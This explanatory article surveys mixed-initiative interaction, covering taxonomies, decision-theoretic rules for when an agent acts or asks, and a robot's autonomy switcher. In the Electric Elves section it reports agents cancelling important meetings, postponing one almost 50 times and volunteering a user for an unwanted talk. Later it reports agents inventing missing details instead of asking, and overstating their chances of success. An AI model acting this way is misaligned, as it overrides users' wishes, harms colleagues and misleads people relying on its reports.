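# Mixed-initiative interaction between humans and autonomous agents: how roles are negotiated and what this means for safety

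## What mixed-initiative interaction is

Mixed-initiative interaction is joint work in which either a human or a machine may start or redirect activity, and the two settle their roles as they go. Researchers first used the phrase for conversations between people and computers. Engineers now apply the idea to remotely operated robots, aircraft, cars and software agents that carry out tasks for people. In most everyday computing, only one side takes the initiative. A search engine returns results when a user enters a query, and a telephone menu takes the caller through a fixed series of questions.

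An operator in a van might drive a tracked robot through a collapsed building, using a joystick and a camera feed. In a low corridor, the robot's laser detects rubble that she cannot see on the screen, and the software slows the robot although she is still pushing the stick forward. Further in, the radio link drops, and the robot continues alone to the last point she marked. After the link returns, the robot stops at a half-blocked doorway and prompts her to steer. She steers it through, then has it search the next room by itself because she has been awake for thirty hours and has a second robot to watch.

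Control here means steering the task at a given moment, and a transfer of control is any passing of it between the parties. An override is taking control without the other party's consent, as the software did when it slowed the robot against the operator's wishes. A takeover request is the machine's signal that the human should resume control, like the message at the doorway. Authority is permission to take control or to decide who has it. The robot in this scene may have very little, perhaps only over its own speed near obstacles. Initiative is starting an action, asking a question or starting a change of roles without being told to. A robot can show initiative without authority, as this one did when it asked for help. Its level of autonomy, meaning how much of the task it carries out on its own, rose and fell throughout the scene.

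The scene is a composite, but engineers have built most of its parts. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) describes a robot by Few and colleagues that used laser and sonar readings to slow down near obstacles and showed scripted messages when its path was blocked. The operator could override its movement at any time with the joystick. Another robot, by Bruemmer and colleagues, could switch modes when its software rated the operator's driving as very bad, based mainly on how often the operator sent commands and how many of them were dangerous.

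### Origins in dialogue and planning

Jiang and Arkin trace the phrase "mixed initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell used it to describe a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. Later dialogue researchers studied who leads a conversation and how the lead passes. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, distinguished shifts of control that the speakers negotiate from shifts in which one of them seizes it. Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997), in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, distinguished leading the conversation from leading the task, since a speaker can open a side discussion to correct a bad proposal while leaving the other in charge of the plan. The idea also has origins in planning research. Ferguson and Allen (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, report that work on programs for making plans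 with a user soon had to address executing and repairing those plans, which are also collaborative tasks. Kortenkamp and colleagues applied the idea to robots in 1997. Two years later Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to office software, with a rule that weighs the expected benefit of acting against the harm of a wrong guess.

### Allen's definition and his levels of initiative

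In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), Hearst, Allen and colleagues presented the idea as a possible compromise between two camps. One hoped that intelligent agents would automate whatever users needed, and the other wanted users to stay in charge through graphical interfaces. Later writers most often quote the definition in James Allen's essay from that collection, which describes mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each agent contributes what it does best. In the most general case, the agents' roles are "opportunistically negotiated between them as the problem is being solved". "Opportunistically" means that whichever agent is better placed when a need arises takes it on, rather than following a role set beforehand.

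Negotiation is only the most general of the four levels of initiative that Allen distinguished. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of search by dialogue, explains each level.

The lowest level is unsolicited reporting, in which an agent passes on critical information as it arises, as when a robot announces that its battery is failing. People also do this to machines. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) gives the example of a telephone system for ordering pizza. The system asks what size the caller wants, and the caller briefly takes the initiative by answering that he would like a sausage pizza. The system records the topping, asks about size again, and later skips the question about toppings. A pizza order has three slots (size, topping and crust), and the paper counts thirteen ways of spreading the three answers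 over one, two or three turns. Only one of these follows the system's own order throughout, so a designer who insists on it rules out the other twelve, which callers might naturally use.

At the next level, subdialogue initiation, an agent starts a side exchange to clarify or correct something and keeps the lead until the matter is resolved. The robot's question at the doorway could start one. Allen reported a study of people planning together in which clarification made up 27% of the mixed-initiative interactions, more than any other type.

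Fixed subtask initiation goes further by letting the agent take the lead on a job that the designers defined in advance. The agent asks any questions it needs to, completes the job, and returns the lead to the user. A robot that can climb a staircase by itself but does nothing else unaided would be an example.

In negotiated mixed initiative, the highest level, the agents decide between themselves who should lead, and each considers whether it is qualified for the task or should leave it to another. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) describes how software can do this. Suppose a user tells an office assistant that she wants to buy a projector. She could be expressing a wish, saying what she is doing on her own, or proposing that they take on the purchase together. The assistant favours the last reading, but a separate component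 first checks whether the proposal makes sense. If she makes the same request again at five in the afternoon, the assistant should ask whether she really wants two projectors. Once both have committed to the purchase, the assistant can raise matters such as the budget. If they have not already agreed on a figure, it reports one it has committed to. If it has no such figure, it proposes one it prefers, or else checks one it believes the user wants, and it asks the user for a figure only if it has none of these.

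Ferguson and Allen contrast this with the usual design of the time, a pipeline in which the user's input triggers a reply from the program. Such a program can ask a question, but it has no goals of its own to pursue between inputs, so it has nothing to negotiate about.

### Jiang and Arkin's stricter definition for robots

Jiang and Arkin found these older definitions too loose for robots, partly because the definitions leave "initiative" itself unexplained. They define initiative as an element of the mission, anything from low-level motion control to the choice of goals. Humans and robots seize it from each other or give it up during the mission. Jiang and Arkin count an initiative as mixed only if every team member has the authority to intervene and take it over, so a system in which only the operator can interrupt does not qualify.

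They describe any given system along three dimensions, which answer the questions of what, when and how.

The number of mission phases in which both the human and the robot may take the initiative is called the span of mixed initiative. A mission has three phases: setting goals, planning, and execution. If the human sets goals and plans while the robot executes, they share no phases and the system is "disjoint". One shared phase makes it slightly joint, two mostly joint, and three significantly joint.

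How a robot decides when to take the initiative depends on how well it can reason about that decision. In a reactive system, a sensor reading directly triggers the shift in initiative, which is fast and suits emergencies. A deliberative system estimates the benefits and drawbacks of a shift from a model of the operator, the task and the surroundings. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

The parties may coordinate handovers explicitly, through warnings, requests or a set protocol, or implicitly, by anticipating each other. Implicit coordination works only if both have an accurate picture of the situation and of each other's duties. Adaptive teams switch between the two as conditions change. In some systems the parties do not coordinate at all, and the one that takes the initiative does not tell the other.

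Jiang and Arkin sorted sixteen published systems this way. Eight were disjoint, although their designers had called them mixed-initiative. In one of these, a search-and-rescue system by Murphy and colleagues, the robot looked for victims and the human navigated, and neither took over the other's job. In seven of the other eight, the human and robot shared a single element, typically the robot's motion. Only the system by Adams and colleagues shared all three, using physiological sensors to detect an operator's stress or panic so that the robot could step in. Only Bruemmer's system used explicit coordination for the hand-off, and one proposal in that work was for the robot to state that it was taking control and let the human veto the change.

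Jiang and Arkin's definition excludes half of its own field, so it is arguably a poor guide to how people use the term. A software agent that reports problems, asks good questions and proposes plans, but can never take over from the user, is mixed-initiative on Allen's lower levels and yet fails their test. The wider sense is more useful for ordinary purposes, but Jiang and Arkin's condition identifies the feature that causes most of the trouble, a machine's authority to take over from a person.

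### Fixed roles, adjustable roles and blended commands

The older approach was to divide the work between people and machines once and keep that division fixed. Early human-factors researchers listed what people do better and what machines do better, most famously in the Fitts list, and designers assigned each function accordingly. Sheridan's supervisory control was slightly more flexible. A human allocates tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them, ideally without needing to step in.

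From the same school comes the ten-level scale of automation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, trace it to a 1978 study by Sheridan and Verplank of robots operated remotely under water. In the condensed form that most people cite, it runs as follows:

1. The human makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
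3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the human.
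10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The scale is still widely used. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the canonical measure of how much decision authority a system has. It is useful for describing a single decision, which is all Sheridan and Verplank meant it for, and their title includes the phrase "elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues object to how later writers used it. The numbering implies that the machine's power increases steadily from level to level, yet a program that filters the options at level 3 may hold more real power than one that picks among options the human can already see. "Autonomy" also has two meanings, the ability to do a job without help and freedom from outside direction. A machine that can do the whole job but waits for orders is autonomous only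 in the first sense.

A more basic gap in the scale, for mixed initiative, is that a level specifies who decides and who acts at one step, but not who may change the level during the work, for example from 5 to 7. The arrangements below differ mainly in who may make that change.

| Arrangement | How the parties divide the work | Who may change the roles during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function allocation | The designer assigns each function in advance | Nobody |
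| Supervisory control | The human assigns tasks to machines and monitors them | Ideally nobody, once the machine has its task |
| Human-initiative control | The human sets the level of autonomy | The human only |
| Adjustable autonomy | The level of autonomy varies with the situation | The human, the machine or both, depending on the design |
| Shared control | Software blends both parties' commands | Often nobody; a rule fixes the blend |
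| Mixed-initiative interaction | Each party takes up what it is better placed to do | Both |

Human-initiative control is the arrangement most often mistaken for mixed initiative. In a system by Wang and colleagues that Jiang and Arkin survey, robots explored on their own, the operator could take control of any of them, and each robot resumed exploring when it had finished the operator's command. Roles changed often, but the robots never took the initiative to change them against the operator.

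Adjustable autonomy is a broader notion because it requires only that the level of autonomy can vary while the system runs. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues note in *Coactive Design* that either the human or the robot can start the adjustment. If both can, the system is also mixed-initiative. Mixed-initiative interaction also includes reports, questions and proposed goals, which the human and the robot can exchange without changing either one's level of autonomy.

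When shared control blends the human's input with the robot's, there is no clear hand-over between them. Jiang and Arkin describe a force-feedback joystick by Horiguchi and Sawaragi. The operator pushes the stick, the robot pushes back when its sensors detect an obstacle, and the net force moves the robot. Chipalkatty and colleagues used a controller that predicts the robot's motion and chooses the command closest to the human's input that still keeps the robot within its limits. In such systems it can be hard to say who is steering at a given instant, because the human and the robot are both doing it.

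### Why designers want changing roles, and why they trouble safety engineers

Disaster work shows most clearly why roles need to change. Jiang and Arkin point out that the first 48 hours matter most for finding victims, and that responders may go for days without sleep. Tired operators make mistakes, so it helps if the robot can take over some of the work. Communication can also fail, and a robot that can do nothing without instructions is then useless. Most rescue robots have worked on a tether, and the only robot that responders lost at the World Trade Center was wireless. The human and the robot also have different strengths, which vary during a mission, so an allocation that was right at the start can be wrong twenty minutes later. For example, a robot's sensors may be better than a camera picture in a dark corridor but much worse in front of a pile of glass.

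For safety engineers, this flexibility means more to analyse. Fixed roles have only one allocation of duties. If either the human or the robot can take each of Jiang and Arkin's three phases, there are eight allocations, and 24 possible transfers between them when one phase moves at a time. Each transfer can go wrong. Hand-overs are risky even between humans: Jiang and Arkin cite a patient in Florida whose surgeons amputated the wrong leg after a miscommunication during a hand-off. When one party is a machine, there is also a risk of mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the machine is in and so about who is doing what. If both parties have authority to take control, they can also enter a conflict for control, in which each repeatedly overrides the other. After an accident, investigators may have to establish who was steering in the final seconds and whether that party had any real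 chance to prevent the accident.

Software agents now raise the problem in offices and homes, where users have not trained as operators. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. The user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting. If the assistant always asks for confirmation, it is of little use, and if it asks too rarely, it goes further than the user expected. Handing a decision back to the user does not always help either, because the user may lack the time, context or expertise to make it well.

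## How an agent decides whether to act, ask or wait

Most methods for keeping an agent from asking too often or too rarely come from decision theory, which studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. For each option, the agent scores the possible outcomes by how good they would be for the user, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, and adds up the results. This total is the option's expected utility, and the agent takes the option with the highest one. Horvitz's 1999 rule works this way, and he tried it in a calendar assistant called LookOut.

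### Horvitz's two thresholds

LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or work out the date and time from the message and open a draft appointment for her to correct. If the message was too vague to identify an hour, LookOut opened the calendar at the most likely week.

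The best option depends on how much each one is worth if she wants an appointment and if she does not. Suppose the values are these:

| | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 |

A question costs her a moment even when she wants help, so it scores a little less than simply acting. When she does not want help, a question is a much smaller nuisance than an unwanted appointment. If p is the probability that she wants one, the expected utilities are:

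- Acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Asking: 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p
- Waiting: 1 − p

At p = 0.2, waiting is best, with a score of 0.8 against 0.64 for asking and −0.6 for acting. At p = 0.5, asking is best, with 0.7 against 0.5 for waiting. At p = 0.95, acting is best, with 0.9 against 0.79 for asking. Waiting and asking score the same when 1 − p = 0.6 + 0.2p, or p ≈ 0.33, and asking and acting score the same when 0.6 + 0.2p = 2p − 1, or p ≈ 0.89. LookOut would therefore wait below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.89, and act above 0.89. If it could not ask, it would wait below 0.67 and act above it.

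These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If an unwanted appointment scored −3 instead of −1, perhaps because it sent invitations to other people, LookOut would still ask at probabilities up to 0.95.

A busy user can move these thresholds in either direction. If she is in a hurry, missing out on help hurts more. Lowering the value of waiting when she wants an appointment from 0 to −1 makes LookOut start asking at a probability of 0.18. If she is absorbed in other work, interruptions hurt more. Lowering the value of an unwanted question to 0.2 and of an unwanted appointment to −2 keeps LookOut silent up to 0.50, and it acts only above 0.92. With the other values as in the table, asking is never worthwhile if an unwanted question is worth less than −0.6.

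Horvitz let users set the values used to calculate the two thresholds, or set the thresholds directly. He treated when to make an offer as a separate problem. He timed people reading email and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a plateau, before they were ready to use the calendar. LookOut delayed its offers to match these reading times.

### When nobody answers

If the user ignored LookOut's question, an animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when she was more likely to want help. Never replying did little harm, since she could still make the appointment herself. A missing reply does more harm when other people are waiting for the answer.

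Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, faced this problem with the Electric Elves, software agents that served their research group at the University of Southern California. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday reached its user through a dialog box on her workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld computer, sometimes with a GPS device attached. Its hardest regular task was judging whether she would get to a meeting on time. She usually knew better than Friday did, but her colleagues might already be in the meeting room while Friday waited for her answer.

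In the first version, Friday learned from past examples when to decide alone and when to ask, using decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features of the situation. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues turned up to meetings while it was still waiting. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. In daily use, this version made some serious mistakes. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

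The five-minute limit was a poor fit because reply times varied so much. On average, users took five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation and an hour to answer on a Palm handheld. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, as Scerri and colleagues assumed in their calculations, 63% of workstation replies would arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from the handheld would.

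Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, which plans the whole sequence in advance, including what to do if no answer comes. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent gives the decision to the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself. A strategy can also include a step D, in which the agent gains time by changing the arrangements with other people, for instance by postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. HDHA would mean that the agent asks, postpones, asks again and finally decides alone.

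To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the human is likely to reply, what waiting costs, and what buying time costs and gains. For a strategy of asking and then acting at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The first term applies if the human replies in time, and the second if she does not.

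The agent should therefore take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the user decide. If that loss does not grow faster over time and her chance of replying stays constant, this point may never come, and the agent should leave the decision with her indefinitely. Gaining extra time is worthwhile mainly when a prompt reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, because it makes little difference if she is about to answer or cannot be reached.

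The values that Scerri and colleagues calculated for the Electric Elves show how much the best strategy depends on the situation:

| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait without limit | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
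| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user participates actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones. The losses in the third column are enormous because the model's penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Asking the user first helps a great deal when she is in her office. It gains nothing when she is away from a large meeting where her presence matters little, and postponing that meeting for her makes the outcome worse.

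### How the Electric Elves planned, and how they did

In the model above, the user stays put, but real users move around and meetings get closer. Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process to choose actions as the situation changed. It describes a problem that unfolds in steps by listing the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. Standard algorithms then compute a policy, which gives the best action in every state, taking later consequences into account.

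The Electric Elves represented each meeting with 2,800 states, which recorded details including the time left, the user's location and whether she had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether she would attend. The reward function penalized keeping colleagues waiting, rescheduling, and contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. Rescheduling the same meeting four times carried an infinite penalty, so Friday could not postpone a meeting 50 times again. Under one of the resulting policies, Friday asked its user, waited when she didn't answer, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

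Ten people used this version heavily from June to December 2000. The agents ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays themselves. They also chose the speaker in five of seven auctions for research presentations and left the other two, which were exceptional, to a human. None of the earlier catastrophic mistakes recurred, and the remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary.

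This is encouraging, though the designers were among the users and there was no comparison group. The agents also led some users to come to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Some users felt they had less privacy now that their location was on a web page.

When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for rescheduling in the model, the number of states in which Friday asked first rose and then fell. If the penalty is small, a mistake hardly matters and Friday can decide alone. If it is extremely large, Friday can be confident that it should not reschedule. Friday needed its user's opinion most between these extremes.

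The auctions were similar from week to week, so the researchers could replace the Markov decision process for closing them with three lines of code that waited for the human and then acted. In tests on logs of real auctions, the two versions closed auctions within hours of each other.

### Planning for the human's attention

Friday incurred a penalty for each interruption, but a person also needs time to understand a situation before she can respond usefully. *Mixed-Initiative Decision Theoretic Planning for Cooperative Control* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and Beynier, 2009) builds this delay into plans for remotely operated robots. Its mixed-initiative Markov decision processes specify when the robot should request the operator's attention, when it should transfer control to her, and what it should do in the meantime. The robot can then call her before it reaches ground that is too risky for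 it.

An agent can also learn from human feedback how much autonomy to use. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a planner with four levels of autonomy, from none to unsupervised. The planner predicts whether a person will approve an action, disapprove of it, override it or give no feedback. It then chooses the level that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost, including the person's help. Its predictions should improve as it collects more feedback.

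In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) proposed including the initiative and the human's engagement in the state, so that the planner can account for how an interruption now will affect the person's willingness to respond later. If the person's engagement is declining, the planner may delay, seek confirmation or carry on alone. They report that the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, so existing algorithms can solve it. Their short paper leaves the proofs and experimental details to a longer version.

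### When language-model agents should ask

LookOut had to guess at only one goal and Friday had only a handful of decisions to make, but an agent built on a language model may receive almost any request, and nobody can write out a table of values for each. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce the estimates itself. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, generates possible answers to a question, and estimates how much knowing the answer would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if this gain is greater than a fixed penalty per question.

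In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Both exceptions came from a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, and the best policy was never to ask, which scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated what the answers would be worth.

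In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a long task, which Dong and colleagues did not cover in their study of whether to ask. They took 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. In more than 6,000 runs with four models, they counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

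The clearest results came from short tasks of 6 to 20 actions. When the goal was unclear, the success rate was 40% without the missing information and 80% with it from the start. Supplying it after 10% of the work gave 78%, but waiting until 30% gave only 50%, and from 70% onwards it made no difference. Information about which data to use helped for longer. The success rate was 33% without it, 46% when it came after 10% of the work and 36% when it came at the halfway point. Supplying it at 90% gave only 25%, perhaps because the agent had already done work that it could neither keep nor repair.

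Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should check the goal within its first few actions. The advice is reasonable, but the steep decline appeared only on the short tasks. When the models repaired code in real software projects, clarifying the goal 90% of the way through still gave 71% success, compared with 46% without clarification. On simulated office work, success was so low throughout that it made no reliable difference when an unclear goal was clarified.

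The researchers also let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 office sessions each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so on average 43% and 50% of the way through, long after a question about the goal would have been most useful. Asking more often did not guarantee success, since Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%.

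An agent cannot always ask early, because it may not yet know what is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks around this problem. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick" pit stops in motor races without a definition of "quick". Most gaps become apparent only as the agent explores the code or the data. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions from the written request alone.

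With all the information supplied, the four models tested solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, the best solved 39% and the worst 5%. On the programming tasks, the best result fell from 85% to 9%. OpenAI's models found few of the gaps and mostly started work without asking. These drops exaggerate what would happen in ordinary use, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing, whereas many real requests have gaps that do not matter. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents given incomplete requests also tended to make up the missing details rather than ask for them.

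Training can help agents ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions. Its questions and success rate both improved, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

None of these three experiments tested what happens when a person does not reply, a problem the Electric Elves had to handle. Dong and colleagues used predicted or simulated replies, Gulati and colleagues inserted the answers automatically, and in HiL-Bench a language model stood in for the human and answered every relevant question. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that transfer-of-control strategies could govern when today's agents act, ask and hand back control. They add that these strategies would have to account for uncertain results from software tools, irreversible actions and unavailable people.

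### When to offer help that nobody requested

An agent with something useful to contribute faces a similar choice, except that a better moment may come if it waits. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in group chats. In the study, 89 people held 35 typed conversations about research or about plans for a trip or event. They then wrote 384 messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, and marked the best point to send each one and the range of acceptable points.

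When 15 models could read a whole conversation before placing a message, 58% of their placements were at a point someone considered ideal. This fell to 19% when they had to decide live, turn by turn, and 46% of their live placements came before anyone would have welcomed the message. Showing them the next five turns raised the share of ideal placements only to 22%. The models' written reasoning suggests why they spoke too soon. In 93% of cases they justified speaking only by the message's relevance to the current turn, and they considered waiting in about one case in 700.

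The task is hard for people too. Outsiders who read the conversations live chose an ideal point 24% of the time, compared with 33% for the best model configuration, and were early in 40% of cases. Even participants in the same conversation matched each other's ideal point only 41% of the time, so no agent could please everyone. However, 77% of the messages had a range that everyone found acceptable, and a cautious agent could aim for that.

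Programming gives better clues to timing, because the work has visible stages. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days as they used an assistant that made 229 offers to improve their code. Developers took up 52% of the offers that came just after they committed a change (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They took up only 31% of those that came after they rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

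*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports a similar pattern from 398 unrequested interventions by a programming agent. Users engaged with 53% of them, ignored or did not notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Breaks between tasks, such as just after the programmer had run the program, were generally good moments to intervene, but offering help at the end of each block of code led to far too many offers.

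These figures support Horvitz's attention to timing, but they measure whether people responded, not whether the help was good. Only 27% of the developers in Kuo and colleagues' study rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. The offers after a commit also differed in content from those after a rejected edit, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Active use fell from 18 machines on the first day to eight on the last, and the developers who stayed may have been the ones who liked the assistant.

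### How much depends on the estimates

All of these methods can fail if the agent wrongly estimates what the user wants, how much harm a mistake would do, or how well it can do the job.

Overestimating the probability that a user wants something can be worse than underestimating it by the same amount. In the appointment example, suppose the true probability that she wants one is 0.60, but LookOut estimates 0.95. It acts, for an expected utility of 0.20, when asking would have given 0.72. If the true probability is 0.95 and LookOut estimates 0.60, it asks, for an expected utility of 0.79, when acting would have given 0.90. With these values, overconfidence loses nearly five times as much expected utility as underconfidence of the same size. The models in Dong and colleagues' experiments gave reasonably accurate probabilities for animal guessing but less accurate ones for medical diagnosis,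 where a mistake would matter far more.

The harm is even harder to estimate, because there is often nothing to check the figure against. Dong and colleagues rewarded a correct diagnosis ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, and gave the tenth question the same penalty as the first. They describe the fixed penalty as a simplification, since accurately modelling people's mental effort is an open problem. Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in Friday's rewards to test how much such choices mattered. Small changes around the values they used made little difference. At some other values, changing the weight on a meeting held without the user altered the policy sharply, so a designer with a different starting point could have built a very different assistant without realising it.

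Agents are also poor judges of their own competence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Suppose an agent is certain that the user wants a job done, and that success is worth 1, failure −1 and doing nothing 0. If the agent expects to succeed 77% of the time, it values acting at 0.54 and goes ahead. If its true success rate is 22%, acting is worth −0.56, so it should do nothing. Asking the user what she wants would not prevent this error, because the agent already knows her goal.

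This overconfidence may be greatest at the start of a task, when a question about the goal can be most valuable. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that controlled agents in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success, and they lowered their predictions as the work went on. A partial remedy is to have the agent look for bugs in its work instead of simply judging whether it succeeded. Of the methods Kaddour and colleagues compared, this gave the most realistic estimates.

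Another remedy is to restrict what the agent may do, regardless of its estimates. Permission prompts for certain actions work this way in today's software agents, and the Electric Elves had an early version. Users could, for example, forbid Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime or from acting without asking in the last five minutes before a meeting. Scerri and colleagues applied the ten rules collected from all their users to a single meeting. This eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states but still left a vast number of possible strategies, and no single user had been able or willing to supply all ten rules.

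## When operator and robot both try to take control

A robot that may take control from its operator has to judge whether she is driving badly. If it takes over when she is driving well, she will probably take control straight back, since she has the authority to do so. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes software that makes this judgement and tests it on a simulated robot and a real one.

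Their robot had two levels of autonomy. In remote driving, the operator steered with a joypad while watching the camera feed. In autonomous driving, she clicked on a destination on a map and the robot drove there by itself. She could change the level at any time by pressing a button. A program called an expert-guided switcher could also change it, in either direction.

### How the switcher measured performance

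The "expert" is a route planner that runs in the background, whoever is driving. It knows the robot's position, its destination and the fixed walls, but it ignores obstacles that are missing from the map, so its speed is an optimistic estimate of what the robot could manage. At each update, the switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed, s_R, from the planner's ideal speed, s_E:

e_t = s_E − s_R

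Robots often slow down for a moment when nothing is wrong, so the switcher smooths this gap over time:

E_t = 0.06 e_t + 0.94 E_(t−1)

Each new gap makes up 6% of the smoothed error, E, and older gaps count for less with every update. In the first version, the switcher changed the level of autonomy whenever E rose above 0.07 m/s, whether the operator or the robot was in control.

Suppose the robot is standing still on a clear route. Because the robot can only accelerate gradually, the ideal speed is never more than 0.1 m/s above its current speed, so the gap stays at 0.1 m/s. The smoothed error starts at zero and after n updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ). That gives 0.0691 after 19 updates and 0.0710 after 20, so the switch happens at the 20th. If the gap were 0.08 m/s, the switch would happen at the 34th update, and at 0.07 m/s or less it would never happen.

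Chiou and colleagues chose the values 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying runs from an earlier experiment in which only the operators could switch levels. They tried many combinations and kept the one whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own, penalizing every switch that matched none of theirs. The threshold therefore roughly measures how much lost speed had prompted operators to switch.

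### Why the first version switched too often

In a small pilot, this version changed the level so often that the researchers found it intrusive and impractical. It was too sensitive to drops in performance, and the error doesn't show what caused them. The error reaches its maximum both when an operator leaves the robot idle to do something else and when she is reversing out of a corner. Taking over would help in the first case but could cause a collision in the second. The replayed runs were also a poor guide to how people would react, because a switch proposed during a replay can't affect what the recorded driver does.

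For the second version, the researchers used fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories at once. They sorted the error into small, medium and large, and the robot's speed into reverse, zero and forward. The switcher then applied three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, leave the level alone.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the level alone.

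When rules conflict, the switcher follows the one that better fits the situation. An error of 0.070 m/s counts as medium to a degree of 0.67 and as large to a degree of 0.25, so the switcher leaves control unchanged. At 0.075 m/s the degrees are 0.33 and 0.50, so it switches control.

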